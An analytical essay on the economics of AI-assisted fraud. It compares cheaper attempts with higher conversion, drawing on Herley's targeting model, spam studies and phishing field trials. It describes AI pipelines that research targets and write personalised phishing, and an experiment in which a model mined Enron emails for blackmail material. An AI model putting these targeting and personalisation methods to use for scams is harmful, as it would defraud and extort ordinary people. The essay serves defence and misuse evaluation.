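# Does Generative AI Change Fraud by Multiplying Attempts or by Raising the Success Rate?

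## How a fraud makes money and where AI can change it

Online fraudsters deceive people or firms by email, message or telephone to take their money. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, can change this in two ways. It can make each approach to a target cheaper, so fraudsters make more of them, or it can make each approach more convincing, so a larger share of targets pay. Both lead to more victims, so the two effects are hard to separate afterwards.

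INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) puts worldwide losses in 2025 at $442 billion, an estimate from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. It also describes AI-enabled schemes as 4.5 times more profitable than others and attributes this to both effects, saying that fraudsters reach more victims and make each interaction more convincing. The 4.5 figure comes from Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, scam operations with visible payments to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each, against $719,000 for operations without them. These figures are revenue, not profit, because they leave out what the operations spent. Blockchain data also doesn't include the people who ignored the scammers' messages, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

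Which effect is larger matters for defence. If AI mainly multiplies attempts, mail filters, limits on new accounts and checks on payments provide most of the protection. If it mainly raises the success rate, people fall for scams they used to see through, so the messages that get past a filter are more dangerous even if it stops the same share as before.

Whether AI multiplies attempts or raises the success rate also matters for testing. Many tests of AI misuse are model-only evaluations, which score what a model writes, or how it does in a simulated conversation, without the accounts, mailing systems and payment channels that a real fraud needs. Such a test can detect that AI makes a message more persuasive, but it can easily miss that AI makes the message cheaper. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) built a test of this sort at the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *A Multi-Turn Framework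 for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They cite earlier research warning that evaluators can misjudge the risk if they focus on capability alone and ignore cost reduction, barriers to entry and scalability.

### The accounting

A fraudster's profit over some period is:

> profit = attempts × (conversion rate × loss per victim × share kept − cost per attempt) − fixed costs
>
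> attempts = fraudsters × attempts per fraudster

An attempt is one approach by a fraudster to one target, together with any conversation that follows. Volume is the number of attempts in the period. The conversion rate is the share of attempts that end with the target losing money. Clicks and replies don't count as conversions, because many people who click never pay. Loss per victim is the amount one person or firm loses to one successful fraud.

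The share kept is what remains after cash-out, which means turning a victim's payment into money the fraudster can safely hold. Fraudsters do this through mule accounts (bank accounts in other people's names), cryptocurrency or hired launderers. Cost per attempt covers labour, computing and delivery. Fixed costs stay the same however many people the fraudster approaches, and they can be small. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. One, a trafficking victim, had heard that a replica investment site, including its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

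### The stages of a fraud

Most online frauds pass through five stages: finding targets, delivering a message, conversing, taking payment and cashing out. The job scams in *Anansi* (2026) illustrate the middle stages. A stranger texts an offer of $250 to $500 a day for a little remote work. Someone posing as a recruiter asks about the target's background, then passes the target to a "trainer", who spends 30 to 60 minutes getting the target to register on a fake company site. The scammers return the target's first small deposits with "profits" on top, ask for larger ones, and disappear after the largest.

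Romance-baiting works in a similar way but takes weeks. The fraudster builds emotional trust and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues call its phases Hook, Line and Sinker. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the first two phases, which are almost entirely typing. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, laundering, technical systems and management.

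AI tools suit some of these stages much better than others. They are well suited to finding targets, especially for spear phishing. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get a click, data or money, and spear phishing tailors them to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers working by hand needed about 23 minutes to look up a target and 10 more to write the email. Their automated tool did both for about four cents. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of the writing alone at $0.002 to $0.004 per email.

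Generative AI is poorly suited to helping with delivery, because a message needs a recipient's address and a sender that spam filters don't yet block, and a language model provides neither. The 2024 study's cost estimate includes about one cent per email for new domain names alone, several times the cost of generating the text.

In the conversation stage, text models translate, polish and draft replies, while face-swapping and voice-cloning tools let a fraudster pose as someone else on a call. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward described translation, reply drafting and short face-swapped video calls as routine. Having one worker run several AI-written chats at once was still being piloted. Agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, could in principle link the stages, and INTERPOL asserts that they can already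 run entire schemes.

People still handle payment and cash-out. In the compounds, senior staff take over once a victim trusts the persona, because a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work. Laundering is a separate business. Chinese-language networks alone processed $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to a Chainalysis estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Besides the words, voices or images that a model makes, a fraud needs complementary inputs, which are accounts, contact lists, delivery, hosting, fake websites and cash-out. Tests can reasonably leave some of these out. Mai and colleagues, for example, divide fraud into planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling, which sensibly covers what a criminal might ask a chatbot about but has no separate stage for moving the money afterwards.

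### A worked example

A hypothetical fraud operation makes 100,000 attempts at $0.20 each and has fixed costs of $10,000. If 0.05% of the attempts succeed, it has 50 victims. It takes $2,000 from each and keeps 60% after cash-out, or $60,000 in total. After paying $20,000 for the attempts and $10,000 in fixed costs, it makes a profit of $30,000. These numbers are invented, but the loss per victim is realistic. Investment Executive reported that Chainalysis put the average cryptocurrency scam loss at $2,764 in 2025, up from $782 a year earlier.

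| Change | Attempts | Cost per attempt | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $0.20 | 50 | $30,000 |
| Cost per attempt halves | 100,000 | $0.10 | 50 | $40,000 |
| Conversion rate doubles | 100,000 | $0.20 | 100 | $90,000 |
| Cost falls tenfold, same budget, conversion holds | 1,000,000 | $0.02 | 500 | $570,000 |
| Cost falls tenfold, same budget, extra targets convert at a fifth of the rate | 1,000,000 | $0.02 | 140 | $138,000 |

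If the number of attempts is fixed, better conversion raises profit much more than cheaper attempts do. Each attempt brings in 60 cents on average and costs 20 cents, so even free attempts would raise the profit only to $50,000. Lower costs help more when the fraudster uses them to approach more people.

How much it pays depends on who those people are. In the last row the 900,000 extra targets convert at 0.01%, which makes each of them worth 12 cents. At the old cost of 20 cents the fraudster would have lost money on every one and had no reason to write to them. At two cents each yields a dime. (Which targets a fraudster picks as costs fall is a problem economists have worked on in its own right.)

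*How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams*, from the consultancy BCG, forecasts that costs will fall by 90% or more and that successful fraud will at least double. With constant budgets, a 90% fall in costs would let fraudsters make ten times as many attempts. If successes only doubled, the average success rate would fall to one fifth of its old level. The forecast is therefore compatible with AI making the typical attempt less likely to succeed.

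### Splitting a rise in losses

Total losses are volume times conversion rate times loss per victim. The growth ratios of these three factors multiply to give the growth in losses, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total. In the last row of the table, losses rise from $100,000 to $280,000, a factor of 2.8, because volume rose tenfold while the average conversion rate fell to 0.28 of its old level. In natural logarithms, that is 2.30 − 1.27 = 1.03. On this scale, volume's share of the growth is more than 100%, and the lower conversion rate offset over half of what volume added.

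*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to cyberattacks. It models harm as the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker, times the probability of success, times the damage. Uplift is the change AI makes compared with the same actor working without it. The paper distinguishes efficacy uplift, the ratio of the probability of success with AI to the probability without it, from volume uplift, the same ratio for the number of attacks.

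The Chainalysis data allow a rough estimate of how much of AI-linked operations' extra revenue comes from making more transfers rather than larger ones. These operations earned $4,838 a day against $518 for the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates USD17 billion worth of bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone*, and made 35.1 transfers a day against 3.89, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Those are ratios of 9.3 and 9.0, so the number of transfers accounts for about 98% of the gap in daily revenue. But the implied size, under $140 per transfer, is far below the $2,764 average loss, so these figures are probably not averages of the same kind, and the 98% deserves little weight.

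If the transfers are payments from victims, each one is an attempt that has already succeeded. Nine times as many transfers could mean that scammers approached nine times as many people, succeeded nine times as often with the same number of people, or got repeated payments from the same victims. The Next Web interprets the figures as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them", but they don't establish either claim. The figures also compare operations that bought AI tools with others that did not, rather than following one operation over time, and the buyers may already have been bigger.

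### Why volume alone does not reveal the cause

AI can increase the number of fraud attempts either by making each one cheaper or by raising the conversion rate. Even if someone counted the attempts and found a rise, the count alone wouldn't show which change caused it. In the worked example, an attempt earns 40 cents on average after its own cost. Halving the cost raises that to 50 cents, and doubling the conversion rate raises it to a dollar. Either change gives the fraudster a reason to send more messages and gives newcomers a reason to start. Murray and colleagues say of attackers generally that a higher chance of success may draw more of them in.

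The logarithmic split shows which factors changed, but not what caused the change. If a doubled conversion rate attracted five times as many attempts, losses would rise tenfold and the split would assign 70% of the rise to volume, even though nothing had become cheaper. Cheaper attempts and a higher success rate can also occur together, as in the attacker's cost-benefit example in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), where language models cut the time a bulk campaign takes and raise its success rate.

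Separating these effects requires either direct data on the cost per attempt or counts of both attempts and victims in the same population. Such data are scarce. Murray and colleagues wanted them for cyberattacks but found that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes.

### What AI is up against

The answer can reverse depending on what AI-assisted fraud is compared with, even when the data stay the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that 54% of recipients clicked the link in fully automated AI emails, far more than the roughly 12% for control emails but the same as for emails by human experts. For AI emails that a person had checked, the rate was 56%.

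The researchers then estimated profits by multiplying the click rate by the chance that a click turns into money and by a payoff of $136, then subtracting the cost of time and computing. Clicks were the only step they measured. For the chance that a click turns into money, they used a median of 2.35% from legitimate online marketing because they lacked a credible figure for fraud.

On those assumptions, an expert's email brings in about $1.73 and an AI email $1.72. AI therefore doesn't improve on the expert's success rate, and its entire advantage is that each email takes one minute of human time instead of thirty. The researchers assume that the control email takes 15 minutes. Compared with that email, an AI email gets 4.7 times the clicks, and a fraudster can produce 15 times as many per hour. Measured in logarithms, about a third of this gain in hourly revenue comes from clicks and two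 thirds from speed.

A mass spammer who sends the same message to 100,000 addresses spends almost no time on each. Tailoring the messages with AI at four cents apiece therefore makes every attempt more expensive, so any gain has to come from a higher success rate.

In a scam compound, the alternative to AI is a coerced worker. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Replacing these workers with AI would therefore raise the cost per attempt. AI can still be worth paying for if it helps a worker write better or hold more conversations at once.

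The date of the baseline also matters. Murray and colleagues compare AI-assisted attackers with attackers who have no AI, or none that helps them, and they build this baseline mostly from statistics covering the preceding two or three years. That suits the question of what AI has done to crime so far. For a developer deciding whether to release a new model, the relevant baseline is a fraudster who already uses the old one. A comparison with no AI would overstate the new model's effect by including gains that fraudsters already have.

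## What economic theory predicts when attempts become cheap

In the worked example, cheaper attempts let the fraudster approach 900,000 more people, who converted at a fifth of the old rate. A 2012 economic model gives a rule for how many such people to pursue.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why scammers name a country that many people already associate with scams. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and a further 34% named another West African country. Someone who lies about stolen millions can also lie about where they live, and a more plausible email would surely get more replies.

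Herley's explanation is that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but everyone who answers it needs a long individual correspondence. The fraudster earns nothing from a person who gets suspicious halfway through. An absurd opening puts off nearly everyone except the few who might eventually send money. The fraudster loses some possible victims but gains much more by avoiding fruitless conversations.

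### The rule for whom to pursue

In Herley's model, a share d of the population are viable targets, each of whom always brings the fraudster a net gain G if pursued. Pursuing anyone else brings nothing and costs C in wasted follow-up work. The fraudster can't see who is viable but can rank people by available hints, such as where they live or whether they answered an implausible email, and pursues everyone above some cut-off.

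Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people whom the fraudster pursues, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people whom the fraudster pursues. In a population of N people:

> profit = N × [d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C]

Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. It adds mostly good prospects at first and mostly bad ones later. A fraudster should keep lowering it as long as the extra viable people bring in more than the extra non-viable people cost:

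> d × G × (extra tp) > (1 − d) × C × (extra fp)

Rearranging gives the point at which to stop:

> extra tp / extra fp = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

The right-hand side is a threshold. When it is high, only people who look very promising are worth pursuing. The rule is simpler in headcounts. A fraudster profits by continuing until finding one more victim takes G/C fruitless conversations. If a victim is worth $2,000 and a fruitless conversation costs $20, the limit is 100 fruitless conversations per additional victim.

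### Cutting the cost of a conversation

Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable, and a scammer gains $2,000 from each victim and loses $20 on each conversation that fails. The threshold is 9,999 × ($20 / $2,000), or about 100. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to $0.20, the threshold falls to about 1.

How many more victims this produces depends on how well the fraudster can rank people. In Herley's main example, the ranking places a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. At a threshold of 100, the fraudster pursues 5.18% of viable people and 0.029% of the others. At a threshold of 1, the figures are 81.8% and 18.2%. The table applies these percentages to a population of one million, of whom 100 are viable. Its last two rows use a ranking that is right 99% of the time, which Herley also considers.

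| Cost of a fruitless conversation | Ranking accuracy | Conversations | Victims | Victims per conversation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90% | 295 | 5 | 1.8% | $4,600 |
| $0.20 | 90% | 182,000 | 82 | 0.045% | $127,000 |
| $20 | 99% | 1,230 | 59 | 4.8% | $95,000 |
| $0.20 | 99% | 50,600 | 95 | 0.19% | $180,000 |

With the 90% ranking, when conversations become cheaper, the fraudster holds about 600 times as many and defrauds 16 times as many people, so the success rate per conversation falls to about a fortieth of its old level. Nearly all the extra profit comes from the wider pool of targets. A fraudster who kept the old cut-off and paid less per conversation would make only about $10,300.

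Whether the success rate rises or falls depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Nigerian scheme, the fraudster emails everyone and uses the wording of the email to sort likely victims from the rest. When conversations cost less, a more plausible email becomes profitable, so more people answer and the number of victims per million emails rises from 5 to 82. The success rate per email rises sixteenfold, while the rate per conversation falls sharply. Two studies of the same operation could therefore report opposite trends if one counted emails and the other counted conversations, even if AI had made nobody more persuasive. If the fraudster instead sorts people before writing to them, every approach starts a conversation, and the success rate per approach also falls as conversations become cheaper.

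Using AI to research targets raises both the number of victims and the success rate per conversation, because fraudsters can rank targets better. The third row shows this case, with conversation still expensive. Herley doubted that fraudsters could rank people this accurately when victims are rare, because learning a good ranking might require hundreds of known victims, and finding those already takes a good ranking. Cheap conversation probably eases this problem too, since a fraudster can learn from thousands of failures that cost cents each.

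### How well the assumptions hold

Herley's model keeps the share of viable people, d, fixed, but AI might raise it by making the fraud more convincing. A tenfold rise in d lowers the threshold almost exactly as much as a tenfold fall in C, the cost of a conversation. Starting from the table's first row, either change leads the fraudster to hold about 15,000 conversations per million people. These yield 36 victims if C falls and 358 if d rises.

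The success rate per conversation starts at 1.8% and becomes 0.24% in the first case and 2.4% in the second. So even if AI made ten times as many people susceptible, success per conversation would rise by only about a third, because the fraudster would respond by pursuing weaker prospects. This assumes that newly susceptible people are as easy to pick out as those who already were. A conversion rate that barely changes is therefore poor evidence that AI has not made fraud more persuasive.

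AI might also be less persuasive than a human fraudster. Suppose its success rate per conversation is half the human's, but each conversation costs $0.20 instead of $20. The AI would still find about 35 victims in the million, compared with the human's 5. Even with a tenth of the human's success rate, it would make a profit of about $4,200, close to the human's $4,600. A model could therefore be useful to fraudsters even if tests show that it is less persuasive than a person.

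An AI-run scam conversation can cost much less than $0.20 in computing. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten AI models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the buyer pays up to $70 for delivery of free patio furniture that never arrives. Running both sides of 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, the scam would cover its computing costs if one person in about 4,700 paid the full fee. The buyers were AI models too, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people would pay. Squire also left out the marketplace and payment accounts that a real scammer would need.

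Longer frauds won't become this cheap while people still handle the final stage. In romance-baiting, if a target backs out after senior staff have taken over, their expensive work is wasted. The fraudster has a reason to screen targets again just before the handover, however cheap the earlier weeks of chat were. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) contains a formal model with this kind of screening, in which the scammer moves from building trust to asking for money only as they become more confident that the other party is a genuine victim.

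Herley's rule also assumes that the fraudster has enough money to continue through a run of failures. In one of his examples, a conversation costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. A fraudster with $10,000 can afford 500 conversations and has about a 60% chance of going broke before finding a victim. At $0.20 per conversation, the same money pays for 50,000 conversations, which would yield about 50 victims at the same success rate. Cheaper conversations therefore help newcomers with little money most, and could increase the number of fraudsters as well as the number of attempts each one makes.

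There is little evidence that real scammers behave as Herley describes. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counted emails without knowing which ones worked. Inexperienced scammers might simply copy the Nigerian story because it is cheap and used to work, while a few better-written emails make most of the money. This is a fair objection to his account of the Nigerian emails, but the rule doesn't depend on that account. It follows from the costs and gains of any profit-maximising fraudster.

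### Mass email before generative AI

Spam was cheap to send long before language models existed, and *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often recipients tried to buy what it advertised. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Over 26 days they tracked almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy. Only 28 recipients tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails.

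Those purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. At the retail price of just under $80 per million emails, delivery would have cost more than $25,000. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves, because nobody paying the retail price could have made money. Scaling up from the roughly 1.5% they had intercepted, they estimated that the network's whole pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day.

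They also warned strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns. The emails advertised products and did not lead to the long conversations that many frauds need. Revenue came to about $8 per million emails. Having AI write each message separately would cost $2,000 per million at $0.002 per email, the lowest figure in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. Tailored emails would need about 250 times as many sales just to pay for the writing.

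Cheaper writing saves such a mailer almost nothing, and Storm's software already varied the wording automatically to get past filters. Generative AI can save far more on the work after a reply, or on research that was too expensive to do for each person.

### Tailored attacks on ordinary people

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, argues that most internet users escape harm, although many take few precautions, because an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many people who would be easy to rob are safe because finding them costs too much.

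Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and so has to pick unusually valuable targets. This works only if a few people are worth much more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are.

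AI lowers the amount of money a target must have to be worth attacking. At a hypothetical wage of $10 an hour, the 33 minutes of manual work per email in the 2024 spear-phishing study would cost $5.50, compared with about four cents for the automated tool. If one target in a thousand pays, a fraudster working by hand must take $5,500 from each victim to break even, while one using the tool must take about $40. The tool therefore makes it profitable to target many people who have too little money to justify the manual work.

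Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about hacking in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They say attackers have almost always had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one rich target and putting very little into each of millions. They expect language models to remove this trade-off. Ordinary ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, because nearly everyone wants their files back. A language model could instead read the victim's messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

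To test the idea, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. It correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Processing the whole collection with this model would have cost several thousand dollars. In another test, a model searched a million images from the web at about a cent each, and the researchers confirmed 12 that contained sensitive financial information. That is over $800 per find, which illustrates Herley's point that when victims are rare, even one-cent searches are expensive because almost all of them fail.

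Carlini and colleagues accept that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expect falling prices to change this. GPT-4o-mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at launch, and better at finding passwords in the same emails. Their work is mostly about malware, so it doesn't show that tailored scams succeed more often. But they identify a third way for AI to increase losses, by taking more from each victim. In Herley's rule, doubling the gain lowers the threshold as much as halving the cost, so larger thefts would also make it worthwhile to pursue more people.

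### Crowding, wariness and filters

The calculations so far involve one fraudster who has the population to themselves. In practice cheaper attempts attract competitors, who write to the same people. If entry is easy, newcomers keep arriving until the average attempt only just pays for itself:

> conversion rate × loss per victim × share kept = cost per attempt

If a victim loses $2,000 and the fraudster keeps 60% of it, 20-cent attempts break even when one in 6,000 succeeds, and two-cent attempts when one in 60,000 does. So if the cost per attempt falls tenfold and losses per victim stay the same, the average conversion rate eventually falls tenfold too. Better persuasion would not prevent this, because it would attract more fraudsters until the rate came back down. This is a limiting case, since newcomers also need skills, accounts and a way to launder money. But the closer a particular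 kind of fraud is to this case, the less we can learn from its conversion rate about how persuasive AI is.

It also suggests another reading of BCG's forecast that costs will fall by 90% or more and successful fraud will at least double. If entry is easy, the conversion rate falls to a tenth of its current level, so doubling successful fraud takes 20 times as many attempts, compared with ten times as many if fraudsters' budgets stay constant.

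In Herley's model, the effect of a tenfold cost cut on the number of victims depends on the starting cost. In the example with the 90% ranking, cutting the cost of a conversation from $20 to $2 raises the number of victims from 5 to 36, about sevenfold. Cutting it again to $0.20 raises the number to 82, only slightly more than double, because the fraudster is already pursuing many of the viable people. BCG's lower bound, a doubling, would therefore fit an industry whose conversations are already fairly cheap. BCG gives no method, so we can't tell whether it had this in mind.

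In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) find some evidence of crowding in discussions of AI on cybercrime forums, drawn from a collection of more than 100 million posts. They treat saturation, including competition over the same resources, as the last stage in the growth of a criminal business. They conclude that saturation and the safeguards built into AI models are both limiting new AI-related harms. Most of the disruption they found was in activities that were already heavily automated, such as manipulating search rankings and running social media bots, and in some romance scams. Their study leaves out organised crime, so it provides little evidence about scam compounds.

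A flood of scams may also make people warier, and theory predicts that the number of victims would then fall disproportionately. In one of Herley's examples, when the share of viable people falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number of victims falls about 24-fold, because there are fewer viable people and pursuing a smaller fraction of them becomes more profitable. By the same logic, the number of victims would rise disproportionately if people became more vulnerable, whether or not AI was the cause. Schneier (2025), in *Use of Generative AI in Scams*, recommends a primer that also looks at economic and cultural shifts that are making people more willing to take risks and easier to deceive.

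*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) models wariness directly, as a game in which one language model writes a phishing email and another, playing the recipient, decides whether to click. In its worked example, the recipient is a professor who is cautious after earlier phishing training but still clicks 25.4% of the time. The figure comes from the example's assumptions rather than from observing real people, and it measures clicks, not payments.

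Defenders can add fake victims too. Herley suggested this in 2012, since each one wastes the fraudster's follow-up work and makes real victims harder to find. AI lowers the cost of running fake victims, but it also lowers the fraudster's cost of talking to them. In the table's first row, where each follow-up costs the fraudster $20, about 230 fake victims who got past the screening would wipe out the profit. In the second row, where each costs $0.20, it would take more than 600,000. Wasting scammers' time is therefore much less effective when they are automated. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* has the more useful goal of keeping scammers talking until they reveal the mule accounts that receive the money.

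Filters work differently because they can penalise volume itself. Of about 41,000 hijacked computers that Kanich and colleagues observed sending spam in 2008, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Of those that were listed only after they received their orders, half were listed within about an hour and a half. This kind of blocking works however well AI has written the message. If a filter lets through a tenth as many emails as before, each delivered email costs ten times as much to send.

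But a filter raises only the cost of reaching people. In frauds that rely on long conversations, most of the cost comes after someone has replied, and a filter doesn't reverse a fall in that cost. Tailored fraud is also harder to detect by message volume, because a fraudster who takes more from each victim can send fewer messages.

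## Experiments with phishing emails

We can use theory to predict what fraudsters will do if AI makes their emails cheaper or more convincing, but we need experiments to find out whether AI does either. Researchers have studied phishing by sending people harmless emails and counting how many clicked the link. Nobody loses money in these trials, so they measure an early step of a fraud but not the conversion rate.

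The best-known figures come from one small trial, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same click rates but slightly different profit estimates.

### A trial with 101 volunteers

The researchers recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. Volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They didn't know these would be phishing emails or that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers then used a spreadsheet to assign each person at random to one of four groups.

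| Group | Email | Clicked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Edited spam advertising a workshop | 3 of 26 (12%) | 4–29% |
| Human expert | One text for the whole group, offering research posts | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35–72% |
| AI | Researched and written for each person | 14 of 26 (54%) | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | The same, checked and corrected by the researchers | 14 of 25 (56%) | 37–73% |

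The counts are inferred from the published percentages. The two AI groups each produced 14 clicks, so human help made no visible difference, although the researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in the human-assisted group.

AI clearly outperformed the control email, getting 4.7 times as many clicks. The control group had only three clicks, though, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. It's less clear what the control email represents, because the researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until every email client they tested accepted it. That made it better than the spam that filters stop.

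The control email's offer was also unattractive. The email was addressed to "Dear Researcher" and advertised an eight-week workshop for $320, while the expert's email offered students the chance to join research projects as assistants. The workshop began on February 1st, 2024, but the expert's email gave an application deadline in November 2024. If all the emails went out in the same weeks, as random assignment would suggest, the control email advertised a workshop that had ended months earlier.

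Some of the gap between 12% and 54% therefore probably comes from the offer. The expert's email also suggests this, because it did as well as emails that AI had tailored to each person, even though only the recipient's name changed from one copy to the next. Still, about 40% of the survey responses in the AI groups gave the tailoring as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

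Click rates for the AI and expert emails showed no sign of a difference, but the groups were too small to establish that the two are equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from AI being 28 percentage points worse to 27 points better. A formatting mistake also affected the expert group. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link extended over the last 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, though that difference could easily be chance. If the mistake did attract clicks, a correctly formatted expert email would have done worse than the AI ones.

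*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, found in 2023 that human-written emails got far more clicks than AI-written ones. GPT-4's emails got clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method and 19–28% for the control. The 2024 paper attributes the narrower gap to better models. Models certainly improved, but the click rate for AI emails rose by only 10 to 24 percentage points while the rate for human emails fell by 15 to 25, so a good part of the narrowing came from the human emails doing worse.

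### What the emails cost and earn

The earlier profit estimate assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a $136 payment. Heiding and colleagues also tried a lower and a higher share. The table shows their results when they count the fraudster's time as a cost, at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour.

| Clicks that lead to a payment | Control | Expert | AI | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
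| 0.6% | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 | $7.7 |
| 2.35% | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 | $39.7 |
| 7.9% | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 | $141.1 |

For someone who could earn the average US hourly wage of $34.55, AI phishing loses $11.2 an hour in the first row and makes $65.7 in the second. The researchers put the additional cost of building the tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of work. A fraudster would have to email 9,878 people to recover that cost at the middle rate and the lower wage, and 45,860 at the lowest rate. The researchers say the estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

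The study's headline estimate is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but this depends heavily on the cost of the expert's time. The expert makes only $1.2 an hour in the middle row because the model assumes the expert spends 30 minutes on every email. In the trial, however, everyone in the expert group received the same text. If the 30 minutes are spread over the 24 recipients, each email takes 75 seconds and the expert's profit rises to about $80 an hour, not far below AI's $98.

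The expert's click rate comes from a shared email, but the expert's cost comes from individually researched ones. The saving is large for a fraudster who would otherwise research every target by hand, but much smaller for one who can find a story that suits a whole group. The researchers note that a shared email is unlikely to work well on a large and varied audience, and AI's advantage should be greater there.

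### How the figures became facts about criminals

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of research on AI-written phishing, presents the trial's numbers as a description of real crime. It reports that "AI-enabled phishing operations" achieved click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for "traditional campaigns". It attributes these rates to industry reports and lists them next to figures on AI use in phishing emails and on reported losses. Both rates match those in the 101-person trial, which is very probably where they came from.

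If so, the figure for "traditional campaigns" comes from three clicks among 26 university volunteers, on an email that the researchers had edited. The figure for "operations" comes from 14 clicks among another 26 volunteers.

The expert group is also missing, which changes the conclusion. The experts matched AI's 54%, which suggests that skilled people were already this persuasive and that AI makes the same result cheaper. Readers who see only 12% and 54% will think AI works by making phishing more persuasive.

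### A field trial at a German university

A much larger trial produced a different ranking. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's compulsory phishing training. Staff knew a test was coming in the following weeks but not when.

The researchers started with only email addresses. For each address, software searched the web, read the first five results, and had AI models write a profile, choose a suitable sender and compose an email, typically a conference invitation or a request to collaborate. For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same job by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Other staff received a generic email, either a password-reset message written by a person or a survey invitation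 written by GPT-4o.

Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, 24.2% for the human-personalised ones and 3.9% for the generic ones. They conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That comparison overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who clicked on generic emails less often than staff who had some. The 600 people with public information who received generic emails are a fairer control.

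| Email (recipients with public information) | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by a human | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

The rates here are shares of delivered emails, so some differ slightly from the published rates, which are shares of emails sent. In this comparison, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.5. Having AI write a generic email made little difference: across all recipients, the click rate was 3.7% for the AI version and 4.1% for the human version, though the two emails used different stories. The gain came from researching each person, which used to be too expensive for mass mailings.

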